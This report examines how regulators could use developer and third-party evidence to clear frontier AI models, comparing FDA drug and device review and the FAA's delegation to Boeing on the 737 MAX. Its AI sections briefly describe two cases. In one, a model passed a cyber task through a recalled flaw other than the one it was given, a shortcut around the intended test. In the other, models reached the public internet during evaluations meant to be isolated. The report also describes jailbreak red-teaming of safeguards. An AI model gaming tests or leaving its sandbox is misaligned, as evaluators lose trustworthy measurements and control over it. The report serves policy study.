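# Delegated and third-party evidence in the regulatory clearance of frontier AI

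## What is delegated and third-party evidence?

Delegated and third-party evidence is evidence about a product that a regulator relies on but did not produce. A drug company runs the trials that support its own application for approval. An aircraft maker's engineers approve parts of a design on the regulator's behalf, and an accounting firm checks a listed company's books. No agency has the staff to repeat all this work, so the law has to specify whose findings count, for what purpose, and who checks them.

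Governments now face the same problem with frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. (General-purpose models can do many kinds of task and have no single intended use.) When a regulator must decide whether a company may release a frontier model, the company has the model and the logs of its behaviour in training and testing, and employs most of the people who know how to test it. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models.

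Outsiders can query a product once it is public, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers may run some dangerous systems only internally or offer them only to certain customers. Public documents also seldom give enough detail to show the conditions under which a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Developers who let outsiders see more usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public.

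### Designing, collecting and judging

The regulator will therefore take some of its evidence from others, and the value of that evidence depends on who did which part of the work. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) divide an assessment of advanced AI into three steps: developing the method and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging it. They illustrate these steps with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. First, the assessor picks or builds tasks that fit the risk in question. The second step is running the model on those tasks, which can take a good deal of engineering. Finally, the assessor decides what the scores mean, whether to test further and what the developer should fix.

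For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had to consider whether the model could help with cyberattacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, covers all three steps.

The design began with a threshold from OpenAI's own safety framework (a developer's published rules for measuring and limiting severe risks from its models). A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI took some test tasks from public benchmarks, built others, and brought in a security firm, Irregular, which had its own test suites. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, one of these suites gives the model concrete objectives against current, off-the-shelf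 software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Governments can design tests too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", small simulated company networks in which the model starts with a foothold and has to carry an attack through many steps.

Each of the three also collected evidence. OpenAI's experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but on a build that turned out to lack some of the real product's protections. After 12 more hours, it had one that worked on the official release. On Irregular's main suite, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested other models on its ranges, including a late version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10.

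The accounts of Astra differ in their judgements. Irregular concluded that attackers using the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI also had its browser result and a similar one for an operating system, and it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The two findings are compatible because the tests were different, but a regulator who had received only Irregular's report might well have put the model in a lower category. The last judgement was whether to release the model. An internal advisory group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. A regulator with the power to clear models would make that decision instead, possibly on the same evidence.

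Different parties can carry out different steps. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that OpenAI ran in-house, but OpenAI discounted the result because the model's training data may have included the old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that to break in. A regulator who saw only the score would not have known any of this.

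Whoever chooses a test's tasks and computing budget also shapes its result and limits what anyone can conclude from it. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that evaluations with small computing budgets can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model.

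### Four sources of evidence

Evidence can come from the developer, from an outsider the developer pays, from an outsider the government appoints, or from a public body such as the regulator itself. Stein and colleagues describe an idealised version of each. A developer's own staff know the product and can see everything, but they serve a private interest. An outside firm that the developer selects can provide specialists at short notice, but has a reason to be lenient if it wants the next contract. An appointed outsider has a reason to do good work because it must satisfy the government to win its next contract, but tendering is slow and the outsider may need security clearance to see what matters. Public bodies face public scrutiny and can hold legal powers to demand information, but their staffing is inflexible and they tend to build expertise only where an issue has public attention.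 Stein and colleagues add that many appointed auditors have conflicts of interest in practice, for example because they also sell consulting.

Policy debates often use the word "third-party" to cover several of these sources. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists proposals that go by much the same name: independent audits, private bodies that certify models, a single semi-independent testing organisation, government approval before release, and outsiders embedded in AI companies.

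ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking products against requirements, defines "third party" more strictly. A third party must be independent of the provider, meaning free from its control or authority, and must have no interest in the product as a user. Work that an outside body does on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party, so evidence from a consultant whom a developer hires and directs is the developer's own.

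The definition does not specify who pays the assessor. In US federal programmes covering imported food, children's products, medical devices and many other areas, regulated firms generally hire and pay the third parties that assess them, according to *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Payment is also a concern in AI, where many assessors are small and could come to depend on the companies whose models they test, as Tech Policy Press notes. Standards bodies also classify government differently. ISO/IEC count consumer-protection regulators as second parties, along with purchasers and users, whereas NIST, the US standards institute, puts government in a separate category.

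Outside assessors can be useful for reasons other than their independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees particular value in them for highly specialised or classified subjects, where the developer may lack the data or expertise to test its own model.

### Clearance, delegated certification and audit

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. It does not by itself decide any legal question. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), distinguishes testing, which produces information, from attestation, in which someone states, based on that information, that the product meets the requirements. Arrangements for relying on outside evidence differ in who decides whether a model meets the requirements, when, and with what legal effect.

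| Arrangement | Who decides | When | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket clearance | The regulator | Before sale | The developer may not sell the product without permission |
| Delegated certification | Someone outside the regulator, under its authority | Usually before sale, often with later checks | The finding counts in law as showing that the product meets the rules |
| Audit | An outside auditor reports; others decide what to do | Before or after release, often repeatedly | None, unless a law or contract adds one |

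In premarket clearance, the regulator makes the decision, whoever produced the evidence, while in delegated certification someone else makes all or part of it. A designee, often the manufacturer or its staff, may make findings for the regulator. In the European Union, this role may go to a notified body, a certifier that a member state designates and the manufacturer chooses and pays. Carnahan and Phelps give the US example of radio equipment, where private certifiers approved by the Federal Communications Commission certify transmitters, later recheck samples taken from suppliers or the market, and report to the Commission every year. For low-risk products, the law may allow the supplier's own declaration instead, where penalties are adequate and faulty goods can be removed from the market.

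An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. It can include evaluations but also cover things that testing the model would not reveal, such as who has access to its files. Because an audit needs a standard to check against, Brundage and colleagues treat auditing as a complement to regulation rather than a replacement for it.

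An audit alone usually neither permits nor forbids release. Even a formal statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee of its own, as ISO/IEC note, so any legal force has to come from a statute or a contract. In the US, outside bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems are called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the 2026 proposals for them differ widely in the consequences they attach to an assessment. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which favours such bodies, one bill would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a deployment, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter deployment of a model that an outside assessment finds unacceptably risky, and OpenAI would give the government an advisory role.

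### What a frontier developer can submit

The most familiar kind of evidence is the capability evaluation, such as the cyberattack tests above. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on capability, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more than its testers saw. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than a low score is that it is safe.

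Tests of safeguards check whether the protections around a capable model work. For Astra, four private organisations looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. They had "grey-box" access, which is between a customer's access and access to the model's internals, and could see which layer of protection had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, decided for itself which requests the model should refuse and which it should answer. The protected model refused 82.9% of the first group and answered 95.3% of the second. A regulator would want to know whether a result was judged by the developer's criteria, as in the jailbreak tests, or by the tester's own, as in SecureBio's.

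Security assessments cover model theft and tampering. OpenAI reports that it encrypts saved versions of Astra, restricts access to them and isolates the networks used for riskier research. Such a list is an unverified claim until someone inspects the controls or tries to defeat them.

Governance records show how the company makes decisions, including its risk thresholds, its emergency procedures, who can stop a release, and what those people had read when they allowed one to go ahead. OpenAI's advisory group worked from an internal report on Astra's safeguards. The public summary of that report omits details that might help attackers. A regulator could ask for the full report and the advice the group based on it.

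Incident reports record what went wrong, sometimes during the testing itself. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on in one case, while Irregular had intended its tests to be isolated in another. Such reports can change a conclusion that the planned tests left unchanged. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, its own assessment and outside testing by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, both found that the risk from automated AI research was low. On alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents.

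### Who checks the checkers

A regulator that cannot judge every test may instead judge the organizations that run them. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory, certifier or auditor is competent and independent enough for a stated task. It is tied to a task because a laboratory that can run biology benchmarks may not be able to assess whether a spy could steal the model.

The recognition works as a chain in which a laboratory or certifier checks the product, and an accreditation body checks the laboratory or certifier against international standards. The accreditation body must itself meet ISO/IEC 17011, and according to Carnahan and Phelps it attests to its own compliance. The US standards body ANSI explains that regional and international accreditation organisations may add peer review. Unless a government steps in, then, oversight of accreditation bodies depends on self-declaration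 and any such peer review.

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, decides which private laboratories it will recognise for testing equipment used at work. It requires them to meet the international standards and its own rules, and audits them afterwards.

For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialties, overseen by an "auditor of auditors". This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. It would have few organisations to supervise at first, since few can yet assess frontier models rigorously and securely, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

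## How does premarket clearance work when the applicant runs the tests?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and many medical devices, and it relies mostly on studies that the applicants pay for and run. People who call for "an FDA for AI" usually mean its drug review. The agency gets involved in that review years before an application arrives, and it sees much more than the applicant's conclusions.

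### From the first trial to the decision

A company that wants to give an experimental drug to people must first file an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal studies, the manufacturing details and the plan for the first trial. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which stops it until the company has dealt with the problem. This step protects the volunteers, because the drug may harm them and the company wants to move quickly. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, companies sent in 288 responses to clinical holds in fiscal year 2024, and the agency replied to 263 within its 30-day target.

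Trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dosage in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. A large phase 3 trial designed around the wrong question is very expensive, so companies ask the agency to comment on the design first. They requested about 5,200 formal meetings in fiscal 2025, including 309 end-of-phase meetings.

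Much of this discussion concerns the endpoint, the outcome that will count as success, such as survival after two years. A company that could choose its endpoint after seeing the results could measure many outcomes and report the best one. If it measured 20 unrelated outcomes, and each had a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, a useless drug would have a 64% chance of appearing to succeed on at least one.

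Before a key trial begins, a company can ask the FDA for a special protocol assessment. The FDA reviews the full trial plan, including its endpoint, size and statistical analysis, and states whether the design could support approval. It received 133 of these requests in fiscal 2025. Of the 107 it received the year before, it returned 102 within 45 days, and companies revised and resubmitted 19 plans at least once. An agreement also binds the agency, which can change it after testing begins only with the company's written consent or because a substantial scientific issue has come to light.

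After the trials, the company applies for approval. It submits its analysis and data on individual patients, and it must include the case report forms of those who died or left a trial because of an adverse event. The FDA's statisticians can then repeat the calculations and check whether the result depends on a choice the company made.

Suppose a trial puts 500 patients on a drug and 500 on a placebo. On the drug, 300 improve and 100 drop out; on the placebo, 280 improve and 20 drop out. If the company counts only the patients who finished, 75% improved on the drug and 58% on the placebo. If it counts everyone who started, the figures are 60% and 56%. A reviewer who received only the first pair of percentages would badly overestimate the drug's benefit.

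Re-analysis is no use if the data are invented, so the FDA also sends inspectors to trial sites, mostly hospitals and clinics, to compare the submitted data with patients' medical records. *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007), by former FDA reviewer David Ross, describes a safety trial of an antibiotic in which the agency inspected the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, more than 400, and uncovered fraud. The doctor was sentenced to 57 months in prison. Inspectors can visit only a sample of sites, and a site with that many patients is an obvious choice.

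The agency finally approves the drug or tells the company what is missing. For fiscal 2025 it puts the median time to approval at 8 months for priority applications, which are for drugs that could significantly improve on existing treatment, and 12 months for standard ones. In preliminary figures for applications filed in fiscal 2024, 76% of the priority group and 68% of the standard group won approval in the first round of review. The agency can also approve a drug on condition that the company do further studies, which can detect harms too rare or too slow to appear in the trials. It did so for 40 of the new drugs and biological products that companies submitted in fiscal 2024.

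### Devices that resemble devices already on sale

Most medical devices that need the FDA's permission go through a lighter process called 510(k), after a section of the law. The applicant must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the applicant must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The evidence usually comes from laboratory tests, and most applicants do not run a clinical trial. The riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves, need a more demanding approval.

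The comparison saves a great deal of testing, but it only shows that the new device is about as good as the old one, which may have reached the market by comparison with an even older device. The Institute of Medicine reviewed this route at the FDA's request and concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that the route could not become a real evaluation of safety and effectiveness while equivalence remained the standard.

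A 1997 law allows accredited outside organisations to do the first review of some 510(k) files. The manufacturer picks the reviewer and pays it instead of paying the FDA's fee. The reviewer assesses the file, asks the manufacturer to fix any gaps, and sends the file to the FDA with a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to make the final decision, not counting time spent waiting for further information. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* covers October 2022 to March 2026.

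| | FY 2023 | FY 2024 | FY 2025 | FY 2026 (first half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files accepted | 77 | 68 | 67 | 43 |
| Average days with the outside reviewer | 128 | 121 | 101 | 90 |
| Average days with the FDA | 31 | 29 | 41 | 17 |
| Average days in total | 158 | 149 | 141 | 106 |
| FDA decisions within 30 days | 87% | 84% | 71% | 90% |
| Completed files that the reviewer recommended for clearance | 77 of 77 | 67 of 67 | 61 of 61 | 28 of 28 |
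| Of these, files the FDA refused | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Few manufacturers use the programme. The FDA handles thousands of 510(k) files a year, and fewer than 80 of them come through outside reviewers. The report lists nine review organisations, but two of them handled 244 of the 255 files. The FDA usually finishes its part quickly, but the outside review takes three or four months on average, including time the manufacturer spends fixing its file. The report gives no comparable figures for files that go straight to the agency, so it does not show whether the outside route saves time. The apparent improvement in 2026 may also shrink, because 15 of that year's 43 files were still waiting for a decision and the slowest cases are decided last.

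The outside reviewers recommended clearance for all 233 files that reached a final outcome. The FDA cleared 203, refused 9 and closed 21 without a decision, mostly because the applicant withdrew. The recommendations may all have been positive because a manufacturer with a weak file can repair it or give up before the reviewer sends anything to the FDA. Even so, a recommendation that is always positive doesn't help the FDA tell good files from bad ones.

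The agency also asked for more information about once for every four files. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Issues Cautionary Reminder to Medical Device Manufacturers* quotes the agency as saying that it may have to redo all or part of a poor review but wants to avoid doing so routinely. The programme saves the FDA no work if it repeats every review, but it would have cleared the nine devices it refused if it had accepted every recommendation.

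### Fabricated results from testing laboratories

Many 510(k) files include test reports that the manufacturer bought from an outside laboratory. A typical example is biocompatibility testing, which checks whether a device's materials poison cells, cause allergies or damage tissue. In February 2024, FDA warned in *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* that a growing number of these laboratories were inventing data or copying them from other submissions. Many of the laboratories were in China and India.

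At Mid-Link, a laboratory in Tianjin, inspectors saw records in which many animals in the same study had each gained exactly 0.5 gram between weighings. FDA's warning letter, *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024), followed. It reports the laboratory's explanation that when technicians could not get a stable reading from the scale, they added a bit to the previous day's weight. The scientist responsible for the study had not noticed. In an allergy test, the inspectors saw that bandages meant to hold the test material against guinea pigs' skin had fallen off into the bedding, so some animals had not been exposed for the full time.

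The agency discovered the copying by comparing reports with one another. The FDA (2025) told Mid-Link that it had found identical or nearly identical cell-toxicity results from different dates, and identical sets of body weights for different groups of guinea pigs. Such matches are extremely unlikely to be coincidental. If each of ten animals were equally likely to have any of 50 whole-gram weights, two groups would match completely about once in 100 quadrillion tries.

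A manufacturer that bought one of these reports could easily have missed the copying, because it would not have seen the reports sold to other customers. The FDA acknowledged this difficulty in its 2024 warning but still expected firms to notice obviously impossible results. The agency receives reports from all the applicants, so it is much better placed to compare them.

The FDA decided to reject all studies from Mid-Link, past or future, until the laboratory fixed its problems. It did the same to SDWH, a testing institute of Soochow University, and announced both decisions in May 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FDA's Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China* (2025) reported. By late June 2026 it had sent letters rejecting data to three laboratories, according to Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026). It also asked a laboratory in India for a mandatory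 account of all its device studies over five years, according to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026).

The third rejected laboratory was CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou. The FDA's letter to the company (2026) describes mice that gained weight at every weighing and guinea pigs that grew at an almost constant rate. Inspectors also found handwritten observation sheets from a 13-week study on which the pen strokes and signatures were identical from week 2 to week 9. Somebody had apparently photocopied one sheet and changed the week number and date. The laboratory blamed poor training and, for one set of results, a pathologist who had since resigned. Some of the documents it offered in its defence came from SDWH, whose data the agency was already rejecting.

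IAS (2024), an accreditation body, attested in a certificate effective 29 May 2024 that this laboratory met ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. FDA inspectors found the photocopied records in January 2025. The copying went back several years, so some of it may be older than the certificate. Even so, accreditation mainly assesses competence, and a competent laboratory can still invent a result to save time.

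The FDA has also had trouble with its own accreditation scheme, under which it accepts summary reports from laboratories that meet its requirements. It later audited some of these laboratories, and FDA's *Withdrawn ASCA Testing Laboratories* lists four in China that lost their accreditation between January 2024 and January 2026. All four tested the basic safety and performance of devices, not their biocompatibility. According to FDA's *ASCA-Accredited Testing Laboratories*, some of the audits raised doubts about the integrity of data in submissions to the agency.

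A laboratory report is therefore weak evidence if the regulator sees only the conclusion. "No allergic reaction" looks the same whether the laboratory did the test or made up the result. Individual weights and daily records revealed the fabrication at these laboratories. To make similar comparisons for AI benchmarks, a regulator would need the records of individual test runs from several evaluators.

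### Fees, staff and deadlines

The FDA's drug review used 5,153 full-time staff-years in fiscal 2025 and cost $1.76 billion, according to the agency's *Financial Report to Congress*. Fees from drug companies covered 77% of the cost, and public money covered the rest. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data in fiscal 2027. Companies also pay a yearly fee for each approved product, which was $442,213 in fiscal 2026, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

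Congress introduced the fees in 1992, when companies were complaining of long waits and the FDA lacked the staff to shorten them. Several rules separate the money from individual decisions. A company owes the application fee when it submits, whatever the outcome, and the FDA pools the fees instead of spending each one on the payer's review. The agency must also spend a minimum amount of public money on drug review. In fiscal 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million.

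More funding does not guarantee more reviewers. In the same year, the FDA's main drug centre filled only one of four reviewer posts it had created to handle a growing workload, while the agency's unspent fees rose from $297 million to $414 million.

The pressure comes from the industry as a whole. Congress has to renew the fee law every five years, and the current version expires in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA discusses its performance goals, most of which are deadlines, with the drug industry, patient groups and others. Without renewal, the FDA would lose its authority to collect the fees. According to BIO's *PDUFA Background* (2026), layoff notices for thousands of reviewers were prepared in past rounds as the expiry date approached. BIO, a biotechnology trade association, cites this as a reason to renew the law on time, but it also shows how much the agency depends on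 a deal that the industry supports.

The FDA says it has cut review times without lowering its standards. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt et al., 2005) supports that view. The researchers compared drugs approved before and after the industry fees began and found faster approvals, with no statistically significant change in the share that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a severe warning. FDA staff disputed the data in the same journal. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the finding rests on few cases, and drugs approved close to a deadline may be harder to judge. The evidence gives some reason to worry about deadlines and less reason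 to worry about fees themselves. A new regulator could charge fees without negotiating its timetable with the companies that pay them.

### What makes the applicant's evidence usable

The FDA can use evidence from applicants with a stake in the result mainly because it can refuse to approve their products. A company that withholds patient data or turns inspectors away cannot sell its drug, so the agency seldom has to go to court to get information. Agreeing on an endpoint beforehand also makes it hard for a company whose drug misses the target to claim that a different outcome mattered more, or for the agency to ask for a better one. The FDA can check whether the drug met the endpoint by examining the patients' data and visiting the trial sites.

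These checks miss some fraud, so penalties have to deter it. In the late 1980s investigators found that some makers of generic drugs had cheated in the tests meant to show that their copies matched the original. One of them, Vitarine, had submitted the brand-name drug for testing in place of its own. The FDA responded in 1991 with a policy that lets it suspend review of a company's applications if it finds a pattern of false data, until the company shows which of its data are sound. A year later Congress allowed the agency to bar people convicted of such offences from working for drug companies. Making false statements to a federal agency is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases.

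Criminal penalties are much harder to apply to a laboratory abroad. The FDA used the power it had over the three Chinese laboratories, which was to stop accepting their work. Much of the cost falls on device makers, who may have bought the tests in good faith and now have to pay another laboratory to repeat them.

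## What happens when a manufacturer's own staff certify for the regulator?

The FDA relies on applicants' data but decides itself whether to approve their products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also relies on manufacturers' data, but it delegates many of the decisions to them too. When Boeing designs an aircraft, some of its engineers act for the FAA and make findings with legal effect that their colleagues' work meets the safety rules.

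### From individual designees to company units

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate to "a qualified private person", according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*. The agency and its predecessors have used such designees since the 1920s. Most designees were individuals. The FAA would authorise an engineer, often an employee of the manufacturer, to approve a particular kind of work, such as calculations of the load a wing can bear.

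In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company sets up a unit of its own employees to make findings for the agency. The FAA aimed to make oversight more efficient and more uniform, according to its *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). Boeing received its authorisation in 2009.

The change gave companies much more control over the designees. FAA's *General ACODA Briefing*, which covers the people who examine pilots and mechanics, compares the two systems. The FAA appoints, trains and manages individual designees itself. Under an ODA, it appoints and oversees the organisation, which selects, trains and manages the members of its unit. According to *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese, the company also pays the members' salaries, although they answer to the FAA when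 they do delegated work. Their messages to the agency usually go through an administrator who is also a company employee. In return, the FAA expects the company to exercise the same care and judgement as the agency, and can suspend or end the authorisation.

A unit can approve test plans and data, find that parts of a design comply with the rules, and inspect finished aircraft. The FAA still issues the type certificate, which approves a design, and the original production certificate, which lets the manufacturer build to that design. For each project, the FAA decides which findings to make itself, and it can delegate more of them as the work goes on.

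The FAA delegated part of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own staff. The fullest technical account is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance, and later delegated others it had meant to keep.

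Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom only 24 were engineers. The office had to audit the unit and also make the findings that the FAA had not delegated, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. Some of the staff were new and had little experience of certification.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a modified version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. For a modified aircraft, the manufacturer has to show only that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, comply with the rules.

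The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make. This version activated only when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the g-force were both high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

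Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved badly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that case. A control surface has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition, because an aircraft can approach a stall without a high g-force. MCAS could activate again after the pilots corrected the stabiliser.

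The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. After Boeing removed the g-force condition, a single false reading could trigger the more powerful version.

The safety assessment did not reveal the danger. For part of the aircraft's flight range, Boeing classed an MCAS malfunction as "hazardous", meaning it should happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. To meet this target, Boeing multiplied the probability of a malfunction by 1 in 1,000, a standard figure for how likely the aircraft is to be in that part of its range. The system could therefore malfunction once in 10,000 hours and still pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure is meant for choosing flight tests and that using it this way is not standard in the industry.

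Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. If the pilots took nine seconds, MCAS would reach its full 2.5 degrees. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA about it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff.

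The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. On 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

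The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total deaths from the two crashes to 346.

### Delegation, disclosure and expertise

Part of the problem behind the crashes was that the FAA did not have an accurate description of MCAS, so they can't be blamed solely on Boeing certifying its own aircraft. Boeing did not update its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to cover the low-speed version. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports the same failure, citing an investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis,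 too late to influence the design, while Boeing kept the detailed assumptions in internal documents.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but its certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not, according to Courthouse News. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the agency was also relying on Boeing to point out significant changes. Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, so someone who read only one could easily have missed how much the system had grown.

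Boeing also took MCAS out of the draft manual for pilots, which left the FAA board responsible for training without full information about it. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, the next year. Both men had dealt with the FAA on behalf of Boeing as the applicant, so the agency would have faced the same deception even if it had made every finding itself.

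Delegation itself also did harm. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing's unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way, so FAA specialists who understood the system would probably have asked for a separate analysis. That analysis would probably have identified the risk that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose. This argument assumes that Boeing would have described the system to the specialists accurately. If Boeing had given them only the outdated plans, they would have reviewed an earlier, weaker version of MCAS.

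Because Boeing's designees worked inside the company, they had a better chance of learning about the change. But the House committee documented several cases in which designees knew of safety concerns and did not tell the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this "conflicted representation" among the main themes of the committee's report. A designee who keeps quiet is worse than having no designee, because the FAA believes someone is looking after its interests.

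The FAA also lacked expertise of its own, with very few specialists in how people interact with machines. The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance, which allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a problem and three to react. The three-second figure dates back to at least 1968, and the review team could find no study to support it. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. An FAA engineer with every document and full authority over MCAS might therefore still have accepted Boeing's figure.

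The FAA, not Boeing's designees, decided what to do after the Lion Air crash. It told airlines to add a procedure for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual and let the MAX keep flying. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if uncorrected. Boeing was still working on new software when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

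The investigators disagreed about how much to blame delegation. The House committee called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and attributed this to regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. The review team thought that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* took a position between these two. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence.

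For MCAS, the review team's view seems the most useful. Ending delegation would not have given the FAA an accurate description of the system or a realistic estimate of pilots' reaction time. But the team's condition is hard to meet, because the regulator needs enough expertise to notice when a delegated task has become important. A regulator of frontier AI could face the same difficulty if a developer described a model early and then gave it new tools or more autonomy before release.

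### Pressure on the people who sign

A designee who refuses to approve a design may delay a project on which their employer has spent billions. In 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its designees about undue pressure. Of those who answered, 39% perceived such pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress.

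In 2021, the FAA put similar questions to 32 of the roughly 1,400 members of Boeing's unit, and about a third described pressure or obstacles to being open with the agency. Even if the FAA chose the 32 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Neither survey shows how often pressure changed a finding, but both suggest that the problem went well beyond a few bad managers.

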